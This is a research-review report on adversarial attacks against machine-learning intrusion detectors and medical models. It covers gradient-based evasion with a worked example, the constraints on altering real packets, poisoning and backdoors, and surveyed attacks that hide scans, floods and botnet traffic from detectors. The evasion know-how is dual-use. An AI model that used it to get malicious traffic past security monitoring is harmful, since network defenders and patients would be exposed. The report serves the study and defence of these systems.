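# Attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors and medical models, in the laboratory and in use

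## How the detectors and medical models work, and how they are attacked

Companies use machine-learning models to monitor their networks for break-ins, and hospitals use them to read scans, follow patients' measurements and sort through medical records. Each model takes in numbers that describe something, such as a network connection or a chest X-ray, and returns a judgement about it. A training program, rather than a person, sets the rule for that judgement by adjusting the model's internal values, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. This exposes the models to two kinds of attack that ordinary software doesn't face. An attacker can reverse a judgement by making a small, well-chosen change to an input, or change what the model learns by tampering with the past examples. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

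*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the field's standard terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the work on networks, though, assumes an unrealistically strong attacker. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) criticizes papers whose attacker knows everything about the detector or can test it as often as he likes undetected. A real attacker's options depend on which stage of the process he can reach.

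### From a network connection to an alert

When a machine on the internet contacts a company's web server, the data travel as packets, each with a header (addresses, lengths) and a payload (the content). The company's border router passes the traffic to a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), which raises alerts on suspected attacks. Early systems inspected the payloads. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that this can be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation and fails when encryption hides the content. Many newer systems therefore analyse flows. A flow is the set of packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection, summarised as a row of numbers such as the connection's duration and the bytes sent each way.

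Those numbers are the features. A preprocessing step rescales them so that durations in seconds and byte counts in the millions fall in comparable ranges, and turns categories such as the protocol into numbers. The model converts the resulting row into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert and an analyst decides whether to respond. With millions of events a day, nobody reviews those that score below the threshold, so an attack that scores just under it gets through. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

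Detectors commonly reach the judgement in one of three ways. Signature rules look for patterns that a person has written down. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, give the example of a system that searches web requests for the string "phf", the name of a program that attackers were exploiting. Such rules raise few false alarms, but they miss attacks for which nobody has written a rule. Anomaly detection models normal traffic and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but the border between normal and abnormal is hard to draw, which leads to false alarms (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). In supervised classification, the training program fits a boundary between flows already labelled "benign" or "malicious", so someone must have recognised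 the earlier attacks in order to label them.

An outsider chooses what his own machine sends and when, which influences the server's replies. He does not choose how the NIDS computes its features, and he does not see the score or the alert. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the NIDS as one of the best-protected parts of a network, and argue that an intruder with direct access to it has already beaten the defences as a whole. If the company runs its own model, its staff hold the parameters, the feature list and the training data. Often the benign examples come from the company's everyday traffic, and the malicious ones are generated artificially or bought from security feeds. If a vendor supplies the model, the vendor trains it and the company sees little more than the alerts.

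Concept drift, a change over time in the data or in what counts as an attack, makes a trained model less accurate, so operators retrain it on recent data. Traffic that an outsider sends today may therefore end up in the next version's training data.

### From a patient to a clinician or a device

Medical models are part of a longer process than intrusion detectors, and more people are involved. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue for judging such a model as one part of a pathway from test to decision, because the harm of a wrong output depends on who acts on it. The harm of an attack also depends on who acts on the model's output.

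In a chest CT scan, the scanner measures how X-rays pass through the body, and its software reconstructs a stack of images from the measurements. These travel over the hospital network to an archive. A server that runs the model fetches the images, resizes them, rescales their brightness and returns an output such as the probability of a lung nodule and a box around the suspect region. A radiologist looks at this output beside the original images and writes a report, which the treating doctor acts on. The patient can alter almost nothing in this process. Radiographers and service engineers can affect the scanner, and anyone with sufficient rights on the network or the archive, including an intruder who has stolen them, can reach the image files. The supplier usually controls the model. The radiologist can catch a false output, but she is a weaker check where the software also decides which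 scans she reads first.

A glucose reading may be taken and used without a clinician. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes produces a small current that varies with glucose. A transmitter converts the current into a number and sends it by radio, typically every few minutes, to a phone or an insulin pump. In an automated system, an algorithm forecasts the glucose level and adjusts the insulin dose. The wearer can touch the sensor, and the manufacturer can change the software. If the radio link is poorly protected, someone nearby can also change the reading in transit.

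Of the inputs to these models, clinical notes have the most authors. A doctor or nurse types or dictates the text, often pasting in earlier passages. Other hospitals send letters, and in some systems patients send messages or upload their own documents. Software splits the text into short units and feeds it to a language model, which may summarise the record or estimate a risk, and a clinician reads the result. A patient may therefore be able to add text to the model's input without technical skill or a stolen password.

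### The kinds of attack

Intruders were evading network detectors before those detectors used machine learning. Ptacek and Newsham exploited differences between how a detector and the machine it protects interpret traffic. The detector has to predict how the receiving computer will treat each packet, and when the prediction is wrong, the two reconstruct different versions of the same traffic. All four of the leading commercial products they tested were vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. Research on attacking machine-learning models developed separately, first with spam filters in 2004, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, and then with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that changes too small to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. A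 group led by Battista Biggio independently developed a similar method the same year. A much faster way to compute such changes, which the next part works through, followed in 2014.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. A poisoning attack corrupts the data from which the model learns, either to reduce its accuracy in general or to make it get a few chosen cases wrong. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the model performs normally in tests that lack the trigger. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the input he wants misclassified. In clean-label poisoning, he supplies training samples but cannot set their labels. This restriction matters in practice because the labels often come from a company's analysts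 or a radiologist.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model and is mainly used to measure the worst case. A black-box attack assumes no knowledge of the model's internals, and a grey-box attack assumes partial knowledge. Many black-box methods still assume the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's outputs, either as scores or only as labels. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open in normal use. This is fair for a model offered as an online service, but, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out, it fits a NIDS badly because outsiders never receive the detector's output.

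An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate to stand in for it, build an attack on the surrogate, and try it on the target. An attack that works on both is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six small models that recognize handwritten digits. They distorted images until one model got all of them wrong, then gave the same images to the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Images distorted to fool one two-layer network fooled a similar network 20% of the time and a model of a different design less than 3% of the time. A surrogate therefore works much better if it resembles the target, and to attack a company's private detector, the attacker would also want traffic that resembles the company's.

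### The gradient step and a worked example

The usual laboratory form of evasion is an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its true label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the truth. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

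Under the condition, each number in the input may change by at most $\epsilon$, which keeps the change hard to see in images. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer $t$ minimises the loss for $t$ under the same limit. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this version.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

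$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. The method keeps only the direction, up or down, and moves every number by the full $\epsilon$.

A toy detector with two features shows the effect. Let its weights be $(0.8, -0.5)$ and its bias $-0.5$, and let it report "malicious" when the score is above zero. For a malicious flow with features $(1.0, 0.4)$ the score is

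$$0.8 \times 1.0 - 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.1,$$

and the detector raises an alert. To raise the loss the attacker must lower the score, so he moves each feature against the sign of its weight. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the features become $(0.9, 0.5)$, and

$$0.8 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.03.$$

The detector now outputs "benign". The score fell by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times 1.3 = 0.13$. No other change within the limit would lower a linear model's score more, and any $\epsilon$ above about 0.077 would have been enough to change the output to "benign".

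Because the toy detector has only two features, it takes a fairly large step to produce a drop of 0.13. Goodfellow and colleagues' main point was that the drop grows with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the drop is $\epsilon m n$. At the toy detector's average weight of 0.65, a step of 0.0002 would produce the same drop in a model with 1,000 inputs. Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so the real effect is smaller. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The $\epsilon$ was 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A change of that size is plainly visible, but people could still read the digits.

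Deep networks are not linear, so for them the step is only an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the step as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change, and notes that taking many small steps works better. Withstanding the single step is therefore an easy test for a model. Gradient methods also work less well on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, although Apruzzese and colleagues argue that every type of learned model can be attacked in some way.

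### Feature space and problem space

Suppose an attacker wants to turn $(1.0, 0.4)$ into $(0.9, 0.5)$ on a real network, where the first feature is the packet rate, with 1.0 standing for 1,000 packets a second, and the second is the average packet length, with 1.0 standing for 1,500 bytes. He has to slow his program to 900 packets a second and pad the packets from an average of 600 bytes to 750. The attack must still work at that rate, and the target must accept the padding. He also needs to know or guess the scaling that makes 150 bytes equal to 0.1.

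His traffic also rose from 600,000 to 675,000 bytes a second, a change he did not want. A side-effect feature is one that changes unintentionally when someone alters a real object to change another feature. Suppose the detector also used bytes per second, measured in millions, and a different bias kept the original score at 0.1. Any weight above 0.4 on that third feature would lift the new score back above zero, and the alert would return.

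The arithmetic took place in feature space, the numerical inputs the model receives after extraction and preprocessing. The padding and slowing take place in problem space, among the real objects from which software computes the features, such as packets, scans and blood samples. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write the link as a mapping $\varphi$ that takes a real object $z$ to its features, $\varphi(z) = x$. A feature-space attack finds a row of numbers $x + \delta$ that fools the model, but a problem-space attack has to find a real object whose features do so, and $\varphi$ usually cannot be inverted to produce one. Many flows share the same row of features, and some rows match no flow. For example, no flow has an average packet length of 750 bytes and a maximum of 700. Even a row that some flow could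 produce may be out of reach for an attacker whose traffic must still carry out the attack.

The size of the gap depends on the data. It is very small for a stored scan, because the pixels in the file are almost what the model receives, and someone who can write to the file can make the computed change directly. The hard part is getting write access, which an attacker needs because they can't make such small changes to the patient's body before the scan. An attacker can easily falsify a glucose reading, which is a single number, but only by controlling the sensor or the link. In a clinical note, an attacker can't shift a word slightly from "benign" towards "malignant", so they have to replace, add or delete whole pieces of text, and a clinician may read the altered note.

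## Changing real traffic so that a detector misses it

Pierazzi and colleagues worked out the conditions that a problem-space attack must satisfy. They tested their account on Android apps, but most of it also applies to network traffic.

### What the altered traffic has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues start with the transformations available to the attacker. Someone scanning a company's server for open ports, the numbered entry points at which programs accept connections, can delay his packets, pad them or send extra ones, but he can't drop a packet that the scan needs. The change must also preserve the attack's semantics, meaning that the attack still works. They define this through tests that both the original and the altered object must pass. For a scan, the obvious test is whether it finds the same open ports. The altered object must also be plausible, so that a person who inspects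 it takes it for a normal one. On a network that person is an analyst, who may wonder why a connection keeps carrying packets that the server ignores. The change also has to survive preprocessing, which is whatever happens to the object before it reaches the model. If a firewall discards malformed packets before they reach the detector, adding them doesn't help the attacker.

Side-effect features come from having to meet these constraints. If $T$ is the sequence of changes to the original traffic $z$, and $\delta^*$ is the change that a feature-space attack asks for in its features $x$, the detector receives

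$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ holds the side effects. The gradient doesn't guide $\eta$, so it can push the score either way, and an attacker who aims for a point just inside the benign region may land outside it. He can allow for this by aiming for the row that the model rates as most clearly benign. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the real object will then look at most as benign as that row, and usually less so.

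The feature mapping $\varphi$ usually has no inverse (the inverse feature-mapping problem), so the attacker has to search for changes to the traffic that evade the detector. He can alter the real traffic step by step and keep the changes that help, or he can approximate an inverse and use the gradient as a partial guide.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that the real constraints place on the features. An exhaustive search of the feature space that finds nothing would therefore rule out a real attack, but a successful search does not prove that one exists. They then prove that success in feature space guarantees a real attack if the attacker can also set the features to any permitted values. Someone who can write to an image file can do this, but someone who sends traffic can do it for a few features at most,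 and he can restrict his search to those.

In one attack, researchers cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malicious ones. This took a few minutes per app on average, and the modified apps evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version of it hardened against such changes. An attacker who writes an app controls every byte of the file, but doesn't control all the data in a network connection, because the victim sends part of it.

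### Which features the attacker controls

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) follows the rule that an attacker controls what his machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol frames the exchange. He can therefore change 42 features, mostly the counts, sizes and timing of his own packets and the totals computed from them. The server's replies, the protocol fields, the TCP flags (which open, acknowledge and close a connection) and the initial window sizes (which announce how much data each side is ready to receive) stay fixed. An attacker could write odd values into many of these fields in his own packets, but a wrong flag can break the connection, and a service that listens only on TCP won't answer a packet sent over another protocol. The part of the payload that does the harm, such as a password guess or the code that exploits a bug,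 also has to arrive intact.

Other researchers differ on which features an attacker can change. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) includes the number of packets that the victim sends back among the features an attacker modifies. The attacker can influence that number, for example by requesting more data, but can't set it. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that sorts features by how hard they are to change, with a separate group for those that depend on other features. Dependent features cause problems even when the attacker controls everything they depend on.

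Suppose an attacker sends 10 packets totaling 1,000 bytes over 2 seconds. He pads each packet with 50 bytes to make it look more like ordinary traffic. The padding raises the byte rate, so he sends the packets more slowly to restore the original rate.

| Feature | Original | Padded | Padded and slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
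| Mean packet size (bytes) | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 750 | 500 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Mean gap between packets (seconds) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The attacker has restored the byte rate, but the gaps between packets are now longer and the packet rate is lower. Adding packets doesn't solve this, because the mean packet size equals the byte rate divided by the packet rate. If he keeps both rates at their original values, the mean goes back to 100 bytes. A feature-space attack that changes the mean size to 150 and leaves the other columns alone therefore describes a flow that can't exist.

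The server's replies complicate this, because many detectors compute these features over packets in both directions. If the server sent back 10 packets totaling 4,000 bytes, the original flow has a mean packet size of 250 bytes, and the same padding raises it only to 275. The attacker has to add far more padding to get the same shift. If the server answers the padded request with an error message, the total changes again, and the attacker finds out only after sending the request.

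Researchers who work on rows of features try to repair such contradictions. The repairs in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* keep each value within the range of the training data, round whole-number features and put each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. None of these steps makes the byte rate agree with the byte count and duration. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* links the three by formula, but then shrinks the whole set of changes to fit a size limit, which can break the link again. For example, stretching a flow of 1,000 bytes from 2 seconds to 4 lowers its rate from 500 to 250 bytes a second. Halving both changes gives a duration of 3 seconds and a rate of 375, but 1,000 bytes in 3 seconds is a rate of 333.

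### Whether the constraints protect the detector

If most rows that fool a detector describe impossible traffic, the detector may be safer than published success rates suggest. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying seven standard attack algorithms to the malicious rows of NSL-KDD, an old public dataset of labelled connections, and filtering the results. A row passed if its yes-or-no features were 0 or 1, it had exactly one protocol, and its service and connection status were compatible with TCP. Up to 80.3% of the generated examples failed, depending on the algorithm. The fast gradient sign method and its multi-step relatives were poorly suited because they change every number in a row, including those that stand for the protocol. For most of the attacks, filtering cut the severity of the damage to the classifier by 52.49%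 to 99.84%.

The filter did not weaken every attack. Grini and colleagues built examples on a simple surrogate network and used them against other models. The severity of a multi-step gradient attack on an image-style neural network fell from 54.38 to 0.16. But the severity of an attack that changes only a few features rose from 35.39 to 44.13 against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow according to the most similar flows it has stored. The filter was also lenient, since it didn't check whether byte counts, durations and rates agreed, or whether the attacker had altered the victim's side of the exchange. By the standard of the 10-packet flow, the share of impossible examples could be higher.

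Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset and a newer one. They had expected the rules of network traffic to make detectors harder to fool than image classifiers, but more than 95% of their attempts succeeded in both settings. On NSL-KDD, they needed to change an average of only about four of a model's 123 inputs.

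The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments handled the rules differently. Grini and colleagues ran algorithms that ignore the rules, then discarded the examples that broke them. Sheatsley and colleagues built the rules into the search. Their algorithm picks the feature that most helps the attack, checks whether the new value fits the protocol, and if necessary changes the protocol and clears the fields that no longer apply. The filtering experiment shows that attacks that ignore the rules mostly produce invalid traffic, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks that follow them.

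Sheatsley and colleagues, though, let their attacker make changes that a real one couldn't. They inferred the rules from the training data, treating a feature as compatible with a protocol if the two occurred together in at least one row. In their example, the algorithm takes a file transfer over UDP, relabels it as a different transfer service and moves it to TCP. On a real network that would be a different connection to a different program. The most common changes on NSL-KDD were to raise a count of file accesses and to label the service as IRC, a chat system, because both were typical of benign rows in that dataset. But someone attacking a mail server can't turn the connection into a chat session. The overall success rate was high, but in one run the algorithm succeeded on only 3.99% of attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine, compared with 99% to 100% of floods,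 probes and remote break-ins.

Sheatsley and colleagues anticipated the objection that their changes might destroy the attack. They locked randomly chosen features and repeated the experiment on the attack rows that the model recognised most confidently. The success rate began to fall when about 12 features remained free, and was still just under 50% with only five. This is good evidence that the models can be fooled by changing many different sets of features. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, whose restrictions aren't random. They can't change any of the features that depend on the server's replies, and five features drawn at random may include some of those. The detectors were also mediocre before the attack and classified only about 77% and 75% of test rows correctly. Nobody sent any traffic in this study. Sheatsley and colleagues call it "non-trivial (and intractable)" to construct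 by hand a flow that matches a given row, and suggest that a commercial traffic generator could do it.

Later work has placed stricter limits on how traffic can be changed. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, limited which features may change and to what values, enforced the dependencies between them, and required the altered traffic to keep the statistical distribution of the original. These limits significantly affected the success of white-box attacks on two datasets. Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, designed an attack that security staff can use to test their detectors. It changes the most influential of the features an attacker can alter, and returns the values to the permitted range after each change. They report that it evaded a deep-learning detector on password guessing, two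 kinds of flood and botnet traffic, and that the samples remain functional. But someone has to run the altered attack to confirm that a password guess still reaches the server, because plausible traffic statistics can't show this.

Looser tests are still in use. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves 23 of 29 features towards the average benign flow, then repairs negative values, fractional counts and a few other contradictions. At full strength, every attack ends up with the same values for those 23 features, whether it began as a scan or a flood. Such a test measures how a model responds as its inputs move towards normal, but not whether an attacker could cause that change.

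### Attacks that change the packets themselves

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2021), Han, Wang and colleagues altered the traffic itself rather than rows of data. Their main target was Kitsune, a detector made of small neural networks that learn to reproduce the features of normal traffic. When one of these networks reproduces a packet's features badly, Kitsune treats the packet as suspicious.

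The attacker in this study sees neither the model nor its alerts. He collects benign traffic from a network he controls and uses it, together with his own attack traffic, to train two neural networks. One learns to tell benign features from generated ones and serves as the surrogate. The other learns to produce rows that pass as benign while staying close to the features of the attack. A search program then tries many versions of the attack traffic and keeps those whose features come closest to such a row. It may change the timing of the original packets and insert packets that the victim should ignore, but it never deletes or reorders anything. The inserted packets exploit a weakness that Ptacek and Newsham found in 1998, in which the detector counts something that the receiving machine discards.

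Han and colleagues also limited how much the attacker could change the traffic. In the main tests, the attacker could add up to one extra packet for every two originals and take up to five times as long. The evasion rate is the share of previously detected malicious packets that Kitsune no longer flagged. It fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in most cases when the limits were tightened to one extra packet for every five originals and twice the time. They then replayed the original and altered traffic in a simulated network to see whether the attacks still worked.

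| Attack | Evasion, attacker knows the features | Evasion, attacker doesn't know them | Replay, original against altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 99.42% | 83.46% | Same 8 devices found; 0.8 seconds against 2.4 |
| Fuzzing (sending faulty input to find bugs) | 98.69% | 82.68% | No measure of the effect; 3.8 seconds against 2.9 |
| Flood through a device-discovery protocol | 78.53% | 53.19% | No measure of the effect; bandwidth down 39% |
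| Port scan | 97.66% | 35.56% | Same 3 open ports found; 6.6 seconds against 26.9 |
| Password guessing | 71.81% | 49.50% | No measure of the effect; all 60 guesses sent; 2.8 seconds against 11.3 |
| Flood from many machines | 55.94% | 33.06% | No measure of the effect; bandwidth down 36% |

The two scans are the best evidence here that an attacker can build a valid evasion. They returned the same results as the original scans and took only 20 seconds longer, which would hardly matter to an attacker. Han and colleagues state that the effect of the attack was unchanged in all six cases, but they measured it only in these two. Their reasoning is sound enough for password guessing, since the same 60 guesses should lead to the same result. It doesn't hold for floods, which do harm through their volume of traffic. The constraints do offer some protection against floods. A flood that has lost more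 than a third of its bandwidth may no longer overwhelm its target. The flood from many machines also evaded Kitsune least often, because its features were so far from normal that the permitted changes couldn't bring most of its traffic into the normal range.

Even a high evasion rate per packet can leave some packets that trigger alerts. The botnet test contained about 8,000 malicious packets, so at a rate of 99.42% the detector still flagged roughly 40 of them. Whether an analyst would notice depends on how the system groups its alerts. Evasion rates also varied with the detector's model and features. When Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's model flow features instead of its usual packet-level ones, evasion on the botnet scan fell from 99.42% to 38.89%. With a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the same switch raised evasion from 40.31% to 84.62%.

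The experiment also measured evasion only on recorded traffic, and its replays tested only whether the attacks worked. *TANTRA* (2021), which presents a rival attack based on timing, criticises Han and colleagues for never testing evasion over an active connection, and for preparing all the traffic in advance, which prevents the attack from adjusting to the target's responses or delays. This matters little for a port scan, which can send much the same packets whatever comes back. In a break-in, however, each step may depend on the server's last reply, and an attacker can't record that exchange beforehand.

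*Sneaking Through Security* (2022) alters traffic while the connection is running. The attacker can change only the packets they send, and has seen only part of the flow from which the detector will compute its features. A forecasting method called the Kalman filter estimates how those features will develop, and a program trained by trial and error chooses the next change to an outgoing packet. The evasion rate was at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers and above 90% on some. The attack works under more realistic limits than one prepared in advance, but the paper's abstract does not report what effect the altered attacks had on their victims. This omission is a common complaint in the field. *DeepRed*, which describes a framework for simulated attacks on machine-learning detectors, criticizes earlier studies for altering flows when the malicious activity happens in packets, and for failing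 to preserve what the attack does.

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports the highest recent success rates. Its attack, NetMasquerade, uses a language-model design trained on public recordings of benign traffic to fill in realistic values for individual packets. A second program, trained by trial and error, decides how to change the malicious traffic. NetMasquerade had a success rate above 96.65% against six detection methods in 80 scenarios, and it also evaded methods designed to withstand earlier attacks. "Hard-label" means that the attacker learns the detector's verdict on his traffic but not its score. On a company's own network, that verdict normally goes to the security staff rather than to an attacker.

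## What an outside attacker can learn about a network detector

An attacker who pads his packets to get past a NIDS usually can't tell whether it worked, whereas someone guessing passwords on a website finds out at once whether a guess was right. Alerts appear on a console that only the security staff can open, and the attacker's traffic normally reaches its destination whether or not there was an alert. If he loses his connection two days later, an analyst may have acted on an alert, or someone may have restarted the server.

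Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the attacker already runs at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to stay there unnoticed, so he is an outsider only to the detector. They ask how much power, meaning knowledge or control, he has over each of five elements of the target: the training data, the feature set, the trained model, the feedback it gives, and the depth at which he can make changes.

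### Power over the five elements

An attacker can train a close copy of the detector if he can read its training data, and can poison the detector if he can change them. A company that builds its own detector usually keeps the data on a restricted machine, often in a part of the network that ordinary computers can't reach. A vendor keeps its training data on its own network, so the attacker would have to break in there too, but he could then attack every customer who uses the product. When a detector is retrained, an intruder has some indirect influence over the data through his own traffic, but he can't confirm that the traffic was used unless he can also read the data.

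The trained model is about as hard to reach, because it runs on a machine that only a few devices are allowed to contact. Even an intruder who reached that machine might find only unreadable code.

Features are easier to guess. Every NIDS works from packets or summaries of them, so feature lists overlap, and an experienced attacker can expect them to include durations and byte counts. Apruzzese and colleagues think an attacker probably knows something about the features but would find it hard to learn the full list. Even a stolen training set might not contain it, because some companies store raw packets and compute the features just before training.

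Researchers call a model that answers an attacker's test inputs an oracle. To use a NIDS as one, the attacker has to send suspicious traffic without setting off the company's other defences, which may mean spreading his tests over days or weeks. He also has to see the results. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which he could:

- The detector is linked to a system that automatically blocks what it flags, so he can check which of his connections get through. He needs to know that this link exists and that it applies to his kind of traffic.
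- He gets into the detector's logs or console, which only its administrators can normally open.
- He buys the same commercial product and tests it in his own laboratory as often as he likes. He has to find out which product the company uses, pay for it, and imitate the company's settings and traffic.

An outside attacker can alter packets but can't directly change the features computed from them, unless he controls the software that computes them. The most realistic attacker in this account therefore changes real traffic, knows only some of the features, and has neither feedback nor training data. Apruzzese and colleagues found few published attacks that fit this description. In one that does, Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) altered packet payloads and reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

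Feedback would help an attacker a great deal. In another attack that Apruzzese and colleagues review, a program trained by trial and error evaded botnet detectors in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. The experiments used different detectors, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The review also covers a phishing filter that Google built into Chrome. Anyone could make a web page, open it and see whether the browser warned them. Researchers used this to cut a malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. An attacker can't practise this way against a NIDS, because it runs on the defender's machine.

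### The attack tree and the three routes it leaves open

elShehaby and Matrawy came to a similar view after reviewing evasion attacks published since 2022. They arranged the attacker's options in an attack tree, a diagram that starts from his goal and splits it into the conditions he has to meet. Some conditions are alternatives, and others must hold together. The first split is between changing the row of features and changing the packets. The feature branch needs access that an outsider doesn't have. On the packet branch, he has to keep both the connection and the attack working, and also produce a useful change in the features after extraction. For that he needs to know which features he can move and how the model currently responds to them, so changing real packets doesn't free him from having to know the model.

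An outside attacker could learn about a network detector from an insider or by querying it directly, but elShehaby and Matrawy consider both doubtful. They also object to papers that call an attack black-box while giving the attacker the target's feature list. They argue that an attacker with enough control over the detector to query it freely could try changes one by one and wouldn't need gradients. They leave three routes open: changing traffic blindly, watching the detector's side effects, and building a surrogate from knowledge of its training data. They put the word "practical" in quotation marks for all three.

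The simplest attack is blind padding, which Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) tested in a study of how altered traffic interacts with concept drift. Infected machines inside a company add between 1 and 100 random bytes to some of their packets and correct the checksums so that the receiver accepts them. The attacker knows nothing about the model and gets no feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this kind of attack the most practical against a NIDS, but unreliable. It works better on some models than on others, some blind changes have no statistically significant effect, and some make malicious flows easier to detect.

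The toy detector from the first part of the report shows how padding can backfire. Its weight for average packet length is −0.5, with 1,500 bytes counted as 1.0. If the attacker pads every packet, he adds about 50 bytes on average, which lowers the score by about 0.017. The flow that scored 0.1 still raises an alert. He would need to add about 300 bytes per packet to bring its score down to zero by padding alone. If the weight were +0.5, the same 50 bytes would raise the score by about 0.017, and a flow just below the threshold would trigger an alert. Without feedback, he can't tell which weight the detector uses.

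A side channel is an indirect sign of what a system is doing, such as how long it takes to respond. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) used five: response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They attacked a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of staged attacks and normal traffic. The attacker makes slight random changes to traffic and records the five measures. One statistical method finds when a measure shifts abruptly, and another looks for traffic features whose changes predict those shifts. These methods selected duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. Larger changes to the selected features cut the share of attacks detected from 97% to 44%.

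The detector's overall accuracy fell by about as much, from 99.25% to 48%, but that drop overstates what an intruder could achieve. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also fell, from 97% to 48%. Missed attacks alone can't explain this, so the detector must also have raised many more false alarms on benign traffic. The published procedure changes every row of the traffic data, but an intruder doesn't control what the victim's employees send.

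A more serious problem is how the attacker would get the measurements. Ennaji and colleagues call the observation passive, but don't explain how an outsider would read the processor or memory use of a protected machine. Response times are easier to measure, but they reveal little if the detector works on a copy of the traffic, because it then doesn't delay the original. Processor and memory use may also have little to do with the verdict. A program that counts packets uses more processor time when more packets arrive, even if the model gives the packet rate no weight. elShehaby and Matrawy add that these signals vary with network traffic and hardware, and that collecting them requires a long stay in the network, during which someone may notice the intruder.

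**Surrogates.** *Adv-Bot* (Debatty et al., 2023) describes an attack that aims to hide the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected machines controlled by one person, while the botnet still does everything it is meant to do. The attacker trains surrogate models on traffic captured from the infected machines, without ever querying the real detector. He then builds altered traffic that fools the surrogates and relies on it to fool the real detector too. He changes only durations, packet counts and byte counts, all of which he can influence directly. The paper concludes that fooling a learned NIDS this way is possible.

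According to elShehaby and Matrawy, however, the experiment gave the attacker 50% of the target's training data. An infected machine would provide much less. It can record the traffic that reaches it, but it can't access most of the company's other connections, the analysts' labels, or malicious examples bought from a security feed.

### When the detector retrains

An attacker's knowledge of a model can also go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy measured this by giving an attacker full knowledge of a detector that was then retrained daily. They trained an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network (a design best known from image recognition) and a linear support vector machine on 50 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a traffic dataset divided by day. For each new day, they pooled the traffic so far, drew a random sample and retrained the models. The attacker used one day's model to compute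 changes to the input, with the fast gradient sign method and two multi-step versions of it. The researchers then tested those changes on that model and on the retrained models from one and two days later.

When the attacker's knowledge was one day old, accuracy was back above 90% for every model and every attack. The results for projected gradient descent, one of the multi-step attacks, show how this happened.

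| Detector | Measure | No attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
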